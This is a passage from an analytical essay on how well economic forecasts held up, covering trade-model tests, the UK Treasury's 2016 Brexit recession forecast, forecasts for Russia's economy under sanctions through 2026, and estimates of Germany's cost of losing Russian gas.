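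The argument about correlations also weakens the case against the NAFTA models. Between 1989 and 2009 Mexico had a currency crisis and China joined the World Trade Organization, and both greatly changed North American trade. With only 23 industries for each direction of trade, even models that were right about NAFTA could have produced correlations around zero. The growth of barely traded goods is stronger evidence against the models, because lower tariffs can cause such growth and the models could not produce it. The models certainly forecast trade by industry poorly, and they probably also estimated NAFTA's own effect poorly.

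### What the test misses, and how wide the error bands are

In the example with price rises of 23% and 3%, the shared 3 points might be ordinary inflation, or they might be an effect of the tariffs on all goods, through the exchange rate, wages or business confidence. The model would pass the test either way. Adão and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect when a model is wrong by the same amount for every outcome. A pass therefore supports the model's account of how prices moved relative to one another, but leaves its account of the whole economy partly untested.

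The test also requires the tariffs to be unrelated to other shocks. If the US government chose products whose prices were already falling, or China retaliated against American goods that were already losing customers, those trends would look like errors in the model or hide real ones. The welfare formula also assumes that tariffs are the only domestic distortion, so the test cannot detect losses from other distortions, such as when protected firms gain market power and raise their markups.

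Sampling error alone gives a rough range for the average welfare error of −0.3 to +0.6% of GDP, taking two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Adão and colleagues call the estimated error of 0.15% small, which it is relative to GDP, but it is almost four times the forecast loss of 0.04%. The evidence can rule out a very large effect through these prices, but it can't establish whether the trade war made Americans slightly poorer or slightly richer.

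Errors in the trade data widen the range further, as Sanders found for China's entry into the World Trade Organization. The usual single estimate can lie outside the range that allows for such errors. Rankings of effects can be more reliable than estimates of their size. In a second application, to American highways, the ranges were again wide, but the same three road links ranked as the best candidates for improvement, in the same order.

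The original trade-war estimate gave a loss of $7.2 billion. One standard error in the later test is worth about $40 billion.

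## The Brexit recession forecasts of 2016

In May 2016, a month before Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union (EU), the country's finance ministry forecast that a vote to leave would cause a year-long recession and put about 500,000 more people out of work within two years (HM Treasury, 2016). This forecast could be checked much sooner than the long-run results of a trade model. Britain voted to leave on 23 June, but the economy kept growing and unemployment fell.

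### How the Treasury arrived at a recession

The Treasury compared two scenarios, a "shock" and a "severe shock", with a baseline in which Britain stayed in the EU. It expected a Leave vote to damage the economy in three ways.

The Treasury called the first of these the transition effect. In April it had estimated that GDP would be 6.2% lower after 15 years under a negotiated trade deal and 7.5% lower without one. It now assumed that this loss would start building on the day of the vote, as firms and households cut spending in anticipation. The shock scenario used the first two years of the path to 6.2%, and the severe shock scenario used the same years of the path to 7.5%.

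To estimate the effect of uncertainty, the Treasury averaged six measures of it into an index. The measures included newspaper references to policy uncertainty, the swings that traders expected in share prices and sterling, and surveys of manufacturers and consumers. The Treasury then used a statistical model and more than 25 years of data to estimate how consumption and business investment had moved after the index rose. For the shock scenario, it assumed that the index would rise by one standard deviation, to just below its peak in the recession of the early 1990s, and stay there for two years.

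The third effect was on financial conditions. In the shock scenario, borrowing costs rose by 1.3 percentage points for companies and 0.7 points for households, and investors demanded an extra 0.4 points for holding long-term government debt. The Treasury also adjusted the model until sterling fell by 12%, the average of ten outside estimates. The fall in sterling was therefore an assumption, so its accuracy is not evidence for or against the model.

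The Treasury fed all three effects into a model of the world economy maintained by the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), an independent institute in London. The baseline was the March 2016 forecast by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's independent fiscal forecaster, which projected that GDP would grow by 4.3% over the two years. The table compares the results with what happened. The figures for inflation and unemployment are the peak effects within the two years.

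| Difference from a Remain vote | Shock | Severe shock | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −3.6% | −6.0% | about 1.3% below the baseline by mid-2018 |
| Unemployment rate | +1.6 points | +2.4 points | fell from about 5% to 3.9% by early 2019 |
| Number unemployed | +520,000 | +820,000 | fell; employment grew by almost a million by early 2019 |
| Consumer price inflation | +2.3 points | +2.7 points | peaked at 3.1%, about 1.6 points above the Bank of England's pre-vote forecast for 2017 |
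| Sterling | −12% | −15% | −13% after one year |
| House prices | −10% | −18% | slower growth, no national fall |

The word "recession" made the shock scenario sound worse than it was. Output would shrink by 0.1% in each of four quarters and then grow by 0.2% a quarter, so GDP in mid-2018 would be slightly higher than at the time of the vote. Almost all of the 3.6% loss was forgone growth. In The Spectator, the economist Andrew Lilico pointed out that quarterly falls of 0.2% alternating with quarters of no growth would have reduced output by just as much without counting as a recession.

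The house price figures are easy to misread in the same way. Treasury & Risk's *Brexit could spark yearlong recession* (2016) reported that the severe shock would leave prices about 10% below their level at the time. That was 18% below the baseline, so the baseline must have included a rise of about 10%, and the milder scenario implied roughly flat prices.

### Why the recession did not come

*UK outlook* (Schulz, 2018), a chapter by an economist at the bank Citi for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, reports that GDP grew by 0.5% in the third quarter of 2016 and 0.7% in the fourth. Growth then slowed to an average of 0.3% a quarter in 2017, followed by 0.1% and 0.4% in the first two quarters of 2018. Over the two years GDP grew by about 3%, about 2.3 percentage points more than the 0.7% implied by the shock scenario.

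Part of the miss was baseline error. The New Statesman (2018) quotes the OBR on "doppelganger" studies, a form of synthetic control, which estimated that the economy was 2 to 2.5% smaller by mid-2018 than it would have been without the referendum. If these studies are right, Britain would otherwise have grown by 5 to 5.5%, not the 4.3% in the Treasury's baseline. The baseline then explains 0.7 to 1.2 points of the miss, and the Treasury overstated the damage by the other 1.1 to 1.6 points.

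A higher baseline is plausible because the eurozone, which accounts for about half of Britain's trade, grew faster than forecasters expected. But the doppelganger studies also count damage from before the vote, when nervousness about the referendum was probably already slowing growth. The Treasury's figures covered only the two years after the vote, so the Treasury may have overstated the damage by more than these studies suggest.

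The Treasury's most clearly wrong assumption was that the government would trigger Article 50, the treaty clause that starts a two-year countdown to leaving, immediately after the referendum, as the prime minister had told Parliament it would. The government waited until March 2017. It is hard to say how much the delay helped the economy, because it postponed the negotiations but also prolonged the uncertainty that the Treasury expected to hold back spending.

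The Treasury also made a reaction error by assuming that the Bank of England would leave its interest rate alone. In August 2016 the Bank cut the rate from 0.5% to 0.25% and announced purchases of £60 billion of government bonds and up to £10 billion of corporate bonds. It also offered banks cheap funding, which could support up to £100 billion of lending, so that they would pass on the rate cut.

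The government also loosened budget policy. George Osborne, the finance minister before the vote, had planned to tighten the budget by 4.3% of GDP over three years. His successor halved the tightening in the first year and largely abandoned it after that. This probably supported output. But Schulz's chart shows the change from March 2015 plans, so some of the loosening may have come before the referendum.

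The timing suggests that policy was not the main reason for the early forecast error. GDP grew by 1.2% in the second half of 2016, while the Treasury's forecast path showed a fall of 0.2%. About 1.4 points of the 2.3-point gap had built up within six months of the vote. Interest-rate cuts usually take longer than that to have much effect on spending, though the Bank's prompt action may have helped by calming markets.

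Financial markets also did not react as the Treasury had assumed. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell by half a percentage point to 0.9% the day after the vote, before the Bank had acted. Investors probably expected the Bank to ease policy, as Citi had predicted before the referendum. Share prices fell at first and the extra interest that companies pay compared with the government rose, but both soon recovered. The Treasury's failure to predict lower borrowing costs was therefore partly a reaction error and partly a response error.

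Forecasters' largest error in predicting responses to the vote was about household spending. Before the vote, Citi and the Bank of England expected consumption to be about 8% higher in 2018 than in 2015. They halved that forecast afterwards, but the actual increase was more than 6%. Households paid for the increase by saving less. NIESR reported that saving fell to 1.7% of disposable income in early 2017, the lowest since at least 1963. Schulz suggests that households were less worried than economists about their own finances, and that some bought early because they expected the weak pound to raise prices.

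Firms behaved more as forecasters had predicted. Before the vote, the Bank expected business investment to add 1.8% to GDP between 2015 and 2018. Afterwards, it expected investment to subtract 0.1%. The actual contribution was about 0.3%.

The Treasury's method may explain why it expected uncertainty to do so much damage. Its uncertainty index included two consumer surveys that asked about unemployment, so the index rose whenever people feared a recession, whatever the cause. The sample also included the recessions of the early 1990s and 2008, neither of which began with a vote. The Treasury got similar results when it tested other versions of the index and added measures of share prices and global uncertainty, but these tests could not make up for the lack of an earlier case like Brexit. The Treasury may also have counted some damage twice, because its estimate of how uncertainty affects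 spending already included the effects of more expensive credit, and it then added a separate rise in borrowing costs.

The Treasury's inflation forecast had a similar problem. Schulz estimates that sterling's 20% fall from November 2015 raised consumer prices by about 1.7%. The Treasury predicted a 2.3-point rise from a 12% fall, more than twice the effect per point of depreciation. Most other forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected too little inflation in 2017.

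### What the Treasury disclosed

HM Treasury disclosed most of these assumptions. It said it had assumed that the Bank's interest rate and the government's tax and spending plans would stay fixed, and that uncertainty would remain high for the full two years. It listed the assumed rise in each borrowing cost in a table, and said in its method section that it was not trying to produce a forecast.

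The National Audit Office's *HM Treasury's economic analysis in the lead-up to the referendum* (2017), a review by Parliament's spending watchdog, lists assumptions that did not hold, including that the government would trigger Article 50 immediately and that there would be no policy response. The auditors did not judge whether the assumptions were reasonable, but they criticized the presentation because the Treasury's summary did not draw attention to the uncertainty and Osborne's foreword referred to "economic facts".

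The Treasury's "central conclusion" was that a Leave vote would cause a recession, and it wrote that one "would be expected to follow even in the more cautious scenario", so the defence that this was only a scenario is weak. The Treasury also assumed a fixed interest rate, which was odd for a public warning when a central bank could be expected to respond. It did warn that a different policy response could change the outcome, but it mainly discussed how this could make the outcome worse.

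### How other forecasters did

The National Audit Office compared short-term estimates from four forecasters, and the Treasury's was the most pessimistic. The accounting firm PwC expected a loss of 3.1 to 5.5% of GDP, the OECD 3.3% and NIESR 2.1 to 2.9%. The Treasury also expected the loss sooner, as the other three estimates ran to 2020. Christine Lagarde, then head of the IMF, said that a Leave vote "could lead to a recession", a weaker claim than the Treasury's.

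Economists for Brexit, a group that supported leaving, expected growth to speed up in both 2016 and 2017, but it slowed from 2.2% in 2015 to 1.8% in 2016 and 1.7% in 2017. NIESR's *Brexit forecasters* (2017) notes that every other forecaster in its comparison correctly predicted a slowdown, and that NIESR's own forecast and the OECD's were relatively accurate.

In assessing its own forecast, NIESR admitted that errors had cancelled out. Before the vote it had expected imports to fall by 3.9% in 2017 if Britain chose to leave, but a year later it expected them to rise by 0.2%. Consumption and investment were also stronger than it had forecast. Since GDP counts domestic spending but subtracts imports, the extra spending and the extra imports largely offset each other.

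Forecasters lowered their growth forecasts quickly after the vote, as these annual percentages show.

| Forecast | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, May 2016 (assuming Remain) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Bank of England, August 2016 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| OECD, September 2016 | 1.8 | 1.0 | – |
| IMF, October 2016 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| OBR, November 2016 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Actual growth | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

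Forecasters expected a sharp slowdown in 2017 and a recovery in 2018, but growth weakened gradually. Schulz calculates that the average forecast for total GDP growth between 2015 and 2018 was 6.5% before the vote and 4.4% after it. Actual growth was 4.9%, so the later forecasts were fairly close on the total even though they got the timing wrong.

The November 2016 forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) came closest for 2017. The OBR's *Post-referendum forecast judgements* (2018) found that growth from mid-2016 to the end of 2017 had been 0.6 points above that forecast, which assumed Britain would leave the EU, and 0.6 points below the March 2016 forecast, which assumed it would stay. The November forecast looked better as growth weakened further, and the OBR later wrote that the forecast had "performed remarkably well" on GDP. Full Fact's *How accurate have Brexit forecasts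 been since the referendum?* (2018) judged the November forecast slightly too optimistic, but measured growth from 2015 and so included the weak months before the vote.

This success is much less impressive than a correct forecast before the referendum would have been. By November the OBR knew the result, the Bank's response and the government's plan to trigger Article 50 in March, so it had little room for condition or reaction errors. It still made a baseline error unrelated to Brexit. It overestimated borrowing in 2018–19 because the public finances had been healthier at the time of the vote than the data then showed.

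### Whether the modelling was biased

Patrick Minford, a Cardiff University economist and leading member of Economists for Brexit, argued that the official modelling was biased against leaving. The government was campaigning to remain, and some of the Treasury's choices support his claim. Its April study had included a third arrangement, in which Britain stayed in the single market as Norway does, but the May scenarios left it out. Lilico argued that this arrangement might have produced hardly any short-term loss. Almost all the risks the Treasury discussed were ones that could make the outcome worse.

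None of this proves that officials skewed the results. Charles Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, reviewed the analysis and called its estimates reasonable, and independent forecasters also expected a slowdown. Economists for Brexit, a group with a strong view of its own, got the direction of growth wrong.

The usual reply to Minford is that Britain did fall behind its peers. The OBR said that average quarterly growth had slowed from 0.6% in 2013–15 to 0.4% since the start of 2016, taking Britain from near the top of the G7 for growth to near the bottom. Redwood, a Conservative politician who supported leaving, objected in *One cheer for the OBR* (March 2018) that the OBR itself did not know whether growth had slowed between 2016 and 2017, which was a fair point at the time.

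Investment provides better evidence that the vote had a cost. In December 2018 the Office for Budget Responsibility reported that British investment other than housing had grown by less than 2% since the referendum, compared with more than 6% in every other G7 country. It had kept pace with the others in the nine quarters before the vote. The comparison for the whole economy is less striking, because British GDP growth since the vote was only slightly below that of Germany and France and above that of Japan and Italy. Even good evidence of a cost does not show that the forecasts were unbiased, since a forecast can get the direction right and still exaggerate the size of the effect.

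### The link to the long-term forecasts

The failed recession forecast is weak evidence about whether Britain would be poorer after 15 years. The Treasury based its long-term estimates on a gravity model of trade and investment and on evidence of how trade affects productivity, so they did not depend on consumer confidence in the summer of 2016. Britain was also still in the EU in mid-2018 and trading on the same terms, so the predicted effects of new trade barriers could not yet have appeared.

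The two forecasts did share one element. According to the National Audit Office, the Treasury included a lasting loss of 1% of GDP in every long-term scenario to allow for damage from the immediate shock. Weak investment may have caused some lasting harm, but without a recession there is much less reason to expect the full 1%. The other five points or so of the 6.2% estimate do not depend on the immediate shock.

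Other economists distinguished more carefully between the long-term and short-term effects of leaving the EU. The Independent reported in May 2016 on a letter to The Times in which 196 economists wrote that leaving "would entail significant long-term costs" but called the short-term shock to confidence only "a sizeable risk".

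## The forecasts for Russia under sanctions, 2022 to 2026

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Western governments froze much of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves, cut several Russian banks off from the main network for international payment messages, and banned the export of many technologies to Russia. Forecasters who had expected the Russian economy to grow by 2 to 3% that year soon expected it to shrink by 8 to 15%. The latest official figures show that it shrank by 1.4%, so the error was several times larger than the error in the British Treasury's Brexit forecast.

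### What forecasters expected and assumed

The Russian central bank polls analysts every month. Interfax's *CBR-polled analysts see Russian GDP falling 8%, inflation surging to 20%* reports that the 18 economists who answered between 1 and 9 March had a median forecast of an 8% fall in GDP in 2022, compared with 2.4% growth in the February poll. They expected the rouble to average 110 to the dollar instead of 75, and the central bank's interest rate to average 18.9%. Individual GDP forecasts ranged from −3.5% to −23%, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's GDP expected to drop 8-15% in 2022 on Ukraine invasion* (2022).

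The Institute of International Finance (IIF), an association of banks and other financial firms, was more pessimistic than most forecasters. Hilgenstock and Ribakova (2022), in *Russia*, predicted a fall of 15%, partly because hundreds of foreign companies were leaving or cutting back even where no sanction required it. They thought further sanctions were likely, but their forecast did not include the effects of a trade embargo.

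BOFIT (2022), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, assumed that the war would end fairly soon and that Russian imports would halve. Oxford Economics' *Market panic in Russia has passed, but recession is looming* (2022) assumed that the EU would buy less Russian gas but not ban Russian oil. The World Bank's *Russian Federation*, published in April, included the sanctions already in place and governments' announced cuts in oil and gas purchases. The IMF (2022) assumed no sanctions beyond those announced by 31 March.

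Russian officials were no more optimistic, so Western wishful thinking cannot explain the pessimism. Nabiullina (2022), in *Statement by Bank of Russia Governor Elvira Nabiullina*, gave the central bank's forecast of an 8 to 10% fall in GDP. The Standard's *Russia's GDP decline could hit 12.4 pc this year* describes an economy ministry document whose conservative scenario was a 12.4% fall.

| Forecast | Date (2022) | GDP in 2022 (%) | GDP in 2023 (%) |
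|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts polled by the central bank | early March | −8 | +1 |
| Hilgenstock and Ribakova (IIF) | 23 March | −15 | −3 |
| BOFIT | 28 March | −10 | no recovery |
| Oxford Economics | 30 March | almost −11 | −3.3 |
| World Bank | April | −11.2 | +0.6 |
| IMF | April | −8.5 | −2.3 |
| Russian central bank | 29 April | −8 to −10 | −3 to 0 |
| Latest official outcome | – | −1.4 | +4.1 |

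Rosstat, the Russian statistics agency, first estimated that the economy shrank by 2.1% in 2022. It revised this to 1.2% in December 2023 (Reuters, *Russian economy shrank by 1.2% in 2022, less than previously thought*, 2023) and later to 1.4%, the figure the World Bank now uses.

### How much output Russia lost in 2022

The 1.4% fall understates the damage, because Russia would probably have grown without the war. A year after the invasion, the economist Richard Disney put the loss at 7 to 10% of GDP in the Economics Observatory's *How have the forecasts on the effect of sanctions on Russia held up*. He compared expected growth of 4.3% with falls of between 2.1 and 4.5%.

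That range is too high. Disney's own figures give a loss of only 6.4 to 8.8%. More importantly, the 4.3% was the World Bank's estimate for 2021, not 2022. The World Bank's *Amidst Strong Economic Rebound in Russia, Risks Stemming from COVID-19 and Inflation* (2021) forecast growth of 2.4% for 2022, and Interfax's *IMF forecasts Russian economy will shrink 8.5% in 2022* reports a January IMF forecast of 2.8%. With these baselines and the latest outcome, the loss was about 4% of GDP.

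A baseline of 4.3% growth for 2022 would also have been hard to defend. Russia's economy had grown by between 0.2% and 2.8% a year from 2016 to 2019, and its fast growth in 2021 was a rebound from the pandemic.

The same adjustment also makes the forecasts more pessimistic. The IMF cut its forecast from +2.8% to −8.5%, which implies a loss of 11.3 points, and the World Bank's two forecasts imply a loss of 13.6 points. Forecasters therefore expected roughly three times the loss that occurred. Baseline error cannot explain this, because the IMF would have been right about the loss only if Russia had been on course for growth of almost 10%.

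Most of the World Bank's error came from underestimating spending inside Russia. It expected household consumption to fall by 8.5%, but its data now show a fall of 0.6%. It expected fixed investment to fall by 16.9%, but *An upward 2021-2022 GDP revision by Rosstat* (Gavrilenkov, 2024) reports that investment grew by 6.7% on the revised figures. Household consumption is about half of Russian GDP and investment about a fifth, so the two errors together equal almost 9 percentage points of GDP, compared with a total error of 9.8. Some of the extra spending probably went on imports, which do not count towards GDP.

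### Why the forecasts missed

In *Why did initial estimates get Russian economic performance so wrong?*, Solanko gives three main reasons: oil prices were higher, sanctions were narrower, and government spending was more aggressive than forecasters expected. Solanko is an adviser at the Bank of Finland and counts herself among the forecasters who were wrong.

**Energy revenue.** Russia sold its oil at a large discount in 2022, yet its average export price was still higher than in 2021. Exports brought in foreign currency and tax revenue, which supported the rouble and gave the government money to spend. But forecasters had partly expected the higher price. In forecasts from April and May, Russia's central bank assumed that the oil price would rise by 9%, and the economy ministry assumed 20% (BOFIT, 2022).

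Part of the remaining surprise is baseline error, because oil was already becoming more expensive before the invasion. The price rose further after the invasion as world markets reacted to the war. That further rise is a response error if the forecast was about the combined effect of the war and the sanctions, but a baseline error if it was about the effect of the sanctions on a country already at war.

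On 28 February 2022, Russia's central bank raised its interest rate from 9.5% to 20%, which persuaded many savers to leave their money in the banks. The authorities also made exporters convert 80% of their foreign earnings into roubles. Restrictions on transfers abroad and a collapse in imports reduced demand for dollars. By the end of April, the rouble was back at its mid-February level and the central bank had cut its rate to 14%.

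The analysts who in March expected an average rate of 18.9% and 110 roubles to the dollar had therefore made a reaction error. But this explains little of the miss in GDP. The World Bank and the IMF both took the rate rise and the capital controls into account, and the IMF noted that the rouble had recovered. Interfax's *Russia's inflation could accelerate to 22% in 2022, GDP could fall 9.2%* (2022) shows that the polled analysts even became gloomier once the panic had passed. The rouble's recovery did not end the shortage of foreign parts, and Nabiullina said at the end of April that companies using them were gradually running out of stocks.

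Solanko thinks war spending was perhaps the most important reason. The government raised military spending and soldiers' pay, exempted arms factories from normal labour rules, and subsidized loans to favoured industries, small firms and home buyers. In March BOFIT had expected government spending to fall in real terms, though it listed a large increase as a risk and noted that Russia could draw on reserves and revenues of nearly 15% of GDP.

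This was mainly a reaction error, but it is hard to tell how large it was in 2022. The World Bank had already forecast a budget deficit of about 2% of GDP, and the IMF one of about 4%. Reaction and response are also hard to separate in Russia, because the state owns or directs many of the firms that invest. The investment figures include both a private company's warehouse for Chinese goods, which is a response to sanctions, and an arms factory's expansion on government orders, which is part of the authorities' reaction.

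**Rerouted imports.** The IMF expected imports to fall by about a quarter, the World Bank and the central bank by a third, and BOFIT by half. BOFIT also expected firms in countries that had not imposed sanctions to comply with them anyway, to protect their place in global production chains, but many did not. Solanko cites an estimate that exports to Russia of the goods most needed on the battlefield had fallen by only 40% from pre-invasion levels. If even these goods got through, ordinary machine parts were probably easier to obtain. Nabiullina had said in April that the question was how quickly businesses would find new suppliers. The forecasters expected this to take longer than it did, which is the clearest response error in the Russian case.

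**The scope of the sanctions.** Solanko writes that most forecasters expected broader sanctions than Russia faced, because so many countries had condemned the invasion. Few of those countries joined the sanctions. But the forecasters' written assumptions don't fit this explanation well. The IMF assumed no new sanctions after March, and Oxford Economics assumed no European oil ban. In December 2022 the EU banned seaborne imports of Russian crude, and the G7 countries introduced a price cap of $60 a barrel. The sanctions became tighter than the IMF had assumed, which should have made the outcome worse than its forecast.

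The IMF's chief economist also said that extending sanctions to oil and gas could double the fall in Russia's GDP to 17% by 2023, according to bne IntelliNews' *IMF cuts Russia's growth outlook to -8.5% in 2022* (2022). The measures that followed came later and were weaker than a complete ban, so they did not fully test this forecast. Still, official GDP in 2023 was 2.6% higher than in 2021.

### Whether the Russian figures can be trusted

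All these comparisons rely on Rosstat's figures. *How the IMF naively parroted Putin's fake statistics* (Sonnenfeld, Roach and Tian, 2023) accused the IMF of repeating invented numbers and argued that the economy was doing far worse than Rosstat reported. Russia had stopped publishing data on foreign trade, monthly oil and gas output, and much else, and according to the paper, the IMF's own Russia economists admitted to having "basically zero visibility". The paper also reported that more than 1,000 multinationals, with Russian revenues equal to 40% of pre-war GDP, had left, and that almost every sector had collapsed, with falls of more than 90% in some, such as the car industry.

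Their complaint about missing data is justified, but the 40% figure is a poor guide to GDP. A company's revenue includes the cost of everything it buys from other firms, while GDP includes only the value the company adds. Also, when a foreign owner leaves, a Russian buyer may keep the business running or a local competitor may take its customers.

Rosstat's revisions give some reason to doubt its growth figures. It raised its estimate of growth in 2024 from 4.1% to 4.3% and then to 4.9%, and Gavrilenkov (2026) notes in *Russian macro* that the quarterly figures did not fully match the new annual ones. The Russian economist Alexey Vedev called the large revision for 2022 surprising, according to the Gaidar Institute's *Dr. Alexey Vedev explained whether GDP always shows economic growth*. He added that Rosstat had been revising growth upwards for a long time, so the upward revisions began before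 the war.

Rosstat's revisions for 2022 and 2024 each changed growth by less than a percentage point, which is small next to the forecast errors. For the IMF's forecast of −8.5% to have been correct, Rosstat would have had to hide a loss of 7% of GDP in a single year. Rosstat also reported growth of only 1% in 2025, which an agency inventing good news would be unlikely to do.

A small error repeated every year is more plausible. Statisticians calculate real growth by removing price rises from the value of output. If official inflation were 2 points too low each year from 2022 to 2025, official real GDP would be about 8% too high by 2025. Kasyanchuk, in *GDP data*, points out that the central bank's very high interest rates look irrational if the price of total output rose only 4.5% in 2025, as Rosstat reports. Prices may have risen faster than that, though the bank may have kept rates high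 because it feared higher inflation in future.

Analysts can check some of Russia's official statistics against foreign sources. BOFIT (2026) uses International Energy Agency estimates of Russian oil exports and an international energy review, which shows that exports of oil, gas and coal have fallen significantly in recent years. Neither source covers services, construction or arms production, where most of the doubt lies. BOFIT still uses Rosstat's GDP figures.

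### The forecasts for 2023 to 2026

Forecasters were also too pessimistic about 2023 and 2024. In December 2022 the analysts polled by the central bank expected GDP to fall by 2.4% in 2023, and the government expected a fall of 0.8%, according to Interfax's *Russian GDP could fall 2.9%, consumer prices rise 12.3% in 2022*. GDP grew by 4.1%. In April 2024 the World Bank expected growth of 2.2% for that year, less than half the latest estimate.

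The forecasts for 2025 were better. Interfax's *Russian GDP grows 4.1% in 2024, as in 2023* (2025) lists growth forecasts of 0.5 to 1.5% from the central bank, 1.5% from analysts and 2 to 2.5% from the government. GDP grew by 1%. Interfax's *Russian Econ Ministry lowers Russian GDP growth forecasts to 0.4% in 2026* (2026) reports that the economy ministry cut its 2026 forecast from 1.3% to 0.4% in May. The new figure now looks too low. GDP grew by 0.6% in the first half of the year, according to BOFIT (2026), and Kommersant's *В третьем квартале ВВП России вырос на 1%* (2026) gives Rosstat's preliminary estimate of 1% for the third quarter.

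The Insider's *The GDP crystal ball* compared 25 years of official forecasts for Russia and the world with a simple rule that predicts next year's growth as the average of the last three years, and found that the rule did about as well. The Insider measured errors as a percentage of actual growth, which gives a lot of weight to years when growth was close to zero, but the recent record supports its conclusion. With the figures available at the time, the rule would have given about 1.4% for 2022, zero for 2023 and 2.8% for 2024. Its 2022 figure would have missed the recession but was still closer to the outcome than any forecast in the first table. For 2023, the rule would have beaten the forecasts made in December 2022, but not the +1% and +0.6% that the polled analysts and the World Bank had given that spring. It would have beaten the World Bank's 2.2% for 2024, but done worse than the central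 bank in 2025.

### Delayed or overstated

Supporters of sanctions often reply that the damage was only delayed. Comparing the level of GDP with the path forecast before the war is one way to test this. Analysts polled in February 2022 expected growth of 2.4% in 2022, 2.1% in 2023 and 2% in each later year. The table sets 2021 GDP at 100 and uses BOFIT's forecast of about 1% growth for 2026.

| Year | Pre-war path | World Bank forecast, April 2022 | Official GDP | Official GDP compared with pre-war path |
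|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 102.4 | 88.8 | 98.6 | −3.7% |
| 2023 | 104.6 | 89.3 | 102.6 | −1.8% |
| 2024 | 106.6 | 90.5 | 107.7 | +1.0% |
| 2025 | 108.8 | – | 108.7 | 0.0% |
| 2026 | 110.9 | – | 109.8 | −1.0% |

Forecasters overstated the damage to total output in the first three years. Oxford Economics had expected GDP to stay below its pre-crisis level until the early 2030s, but GDP passed that level in 2023. Official GDP in 2024 was 19% higher than the World Bank had forecast in 2022.

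The forecasts of slower long-run growth look more accurate. In March 2022 the polled analysts halved their estimate of Russia's long-run growth rate to 1%, about the rate at which the economy grew in 2025 and 2026. BOFIT expects growth of only half a percent a year in 2027 and 2028. If BOFIT is right and GDP would otherwise have stayed on its pre-war path, GDP will be about 4% below that path by 2028, roughly the same gap as in 2022.

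Sanctions are only one cause of this slowdown. Years of rapid growth in government spending left Russia short of workers and factory capacity, the central bank's interest rate was still 14% in September 2026, and Ukrainian strikes have damaged refineries and oil terminals. Fixed investment fell by 10% in the first half of 2026, partly because several very large projects were finished or nearly finished.

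GDP also counts tanks as output, just like cars. In 2025 production of "other vehicles and equipment", a category that includes much military output, grew by 32%, while sectors that make up 45% of the economy shrank. Households still gained, as private consumption was about 12% higher in 2025 than in 2021 on the World Bank's figures.

### When war and sanctions arrive together

The table shows the combined effect of the war, the sanctions and the government's reaction to both. A gap of zero in 2025 could mean that neither sanctions nor war spending affected GDP, or that sanctions lowered it by 5% and war spending raised it by 5%. To separate the two effects, economists would need to know how Russia's economy would have fared in the same war without sanctions.

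A synthetic control like the one for Iran cannot provide this, because none of the countries used to build it would be fighting a comparable war. The war also affected other countries' economies, by raising energy prices everywhere and through Russia's cuts in gas deliveries to Europe. Comparing Russian industries that depended heavily on Western parts with those that did not could show which ones sanctions hurt most. But the state moved workers and money towards arms production at the same time, and the comparison would leave out any effect that all industries shared.

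Forecasters were too pessimistic about Russia during an earlier round of sanctions, in 2014, which came with much less war spending. When Russia annexed Crimea that year, they went from expecting growth of 3% to expecting a fall of 1 to 2%, according to bne IntelliNews. The economy grew by 0.7%. That was 2.3 points below the original forecast, compared with the 4 to 5 points forecasters had cut, even though the price of oil collapsed in the second half of the year.

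## The forecasts for Germany without Russian gas

Before the invasion of Ukraine, Germany bought about half of its natural gas from Russia and had no terminal for gas arriving by ship. In the spring of 2022 the German government had to decide whether to stop buying Russian gas, and estimates of the cost ranged from under 1% of GDP to more than 12%. Germany decided against an embargo, but Russia stopped most deliveries that summer anyway. The German case is a clearer test of forecasts than Russia's own GDP under sanctions, because the shock was mainly the loss of one input, whose use economists could measure month by month.

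### What the two sides expected

In *What if?* (March 2022), Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues estimated that an immediate stop to Russian energy imports would cost Germany 0.5 to 3% of GDP in the short run. They thought Germany could buy oil and coal elsewhere, so the forecast depended on gas. Russia supplied about 55% of German gas. Bachmann and colleagues assumed other suppliers could replace only 5 percentage points of this and power stations could save almost 20 more by burning coal. This would leave households, industry and services short by about 30% of German gas consumption.

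A detailed model of production and trade produced a loss of 0.2 to 0.3% of GDP. A much simpler one, in which firms could hardly replace gas, produced a loss of 2.2%. The economists rounded this up to 3% to allow for effects that neither model included, such as households cutting their spending and workers in other industries losing their jobs as a result. They assumed that governments and central banks would offset most of these effects.

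Industry leaders expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans wanted to "destroy our entire economy". Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was "irresponsible to calculate around with some mathematical models". Many people feared a chain reaction in which a gas shortage would stop production of glass, then bottles, then medicines.

*Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports* (Krebs, 2022) modelled this kind of chain. It estimated that an embargo starting in May 2022 would lower GDP by 3.2 to 8% through disrupted production alone, and cited simulations in which weaker demand lowered GDP by another 2 to 4%.

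*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) collects other estimates, from the IMF, Germany's central bank (the Bundesbank), the union-financed think tank IMK and the consultancy Prognos.

| Estimate | Loss of GDP (%) |
|---|---|
| Bachmann and colleagues | 0.5–3 |
| IMF studies | up to 3 |
| Bundesbank | 5.1 |
| IMK | 6 |
| Krebs, disrupted production only | 3.2–8 |
| Krebs, with weaker demand | about 5–12 |
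| Prognos | 12.7 |

Moll and colleagues blame lobbying for the highest figures. A business association paid for the Prognos study, and the German trade union federation paid for Krebs's. But Moll and Schularick were defending a forecast they had helped to write, and lobbying cannot explain all the pessimism. The Bundesbank was also pessimistic and had no such sponsor. A paper by members and staff of the government's council of economic advisers, published in April 2022 by the Frankfurt research institute IMFS, concluded that the loss could be as large as in the financial crisis or the pandemic.

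### How a little flexibility changes the loss

The simpler of the two models is a production function, a formula that gives an economy's output from its inputs:

Y = [α × G^r + (1 − α) × X^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, G is the amount of gas, and X is all other inputs, such as labour and machines. Each is measured relative to its level before the cut, so all three start at 1. α is the share of spending that went on gas before the cut. σ, which the formula treats as constant, is the elasticity of substitution between gas and the other inputs.

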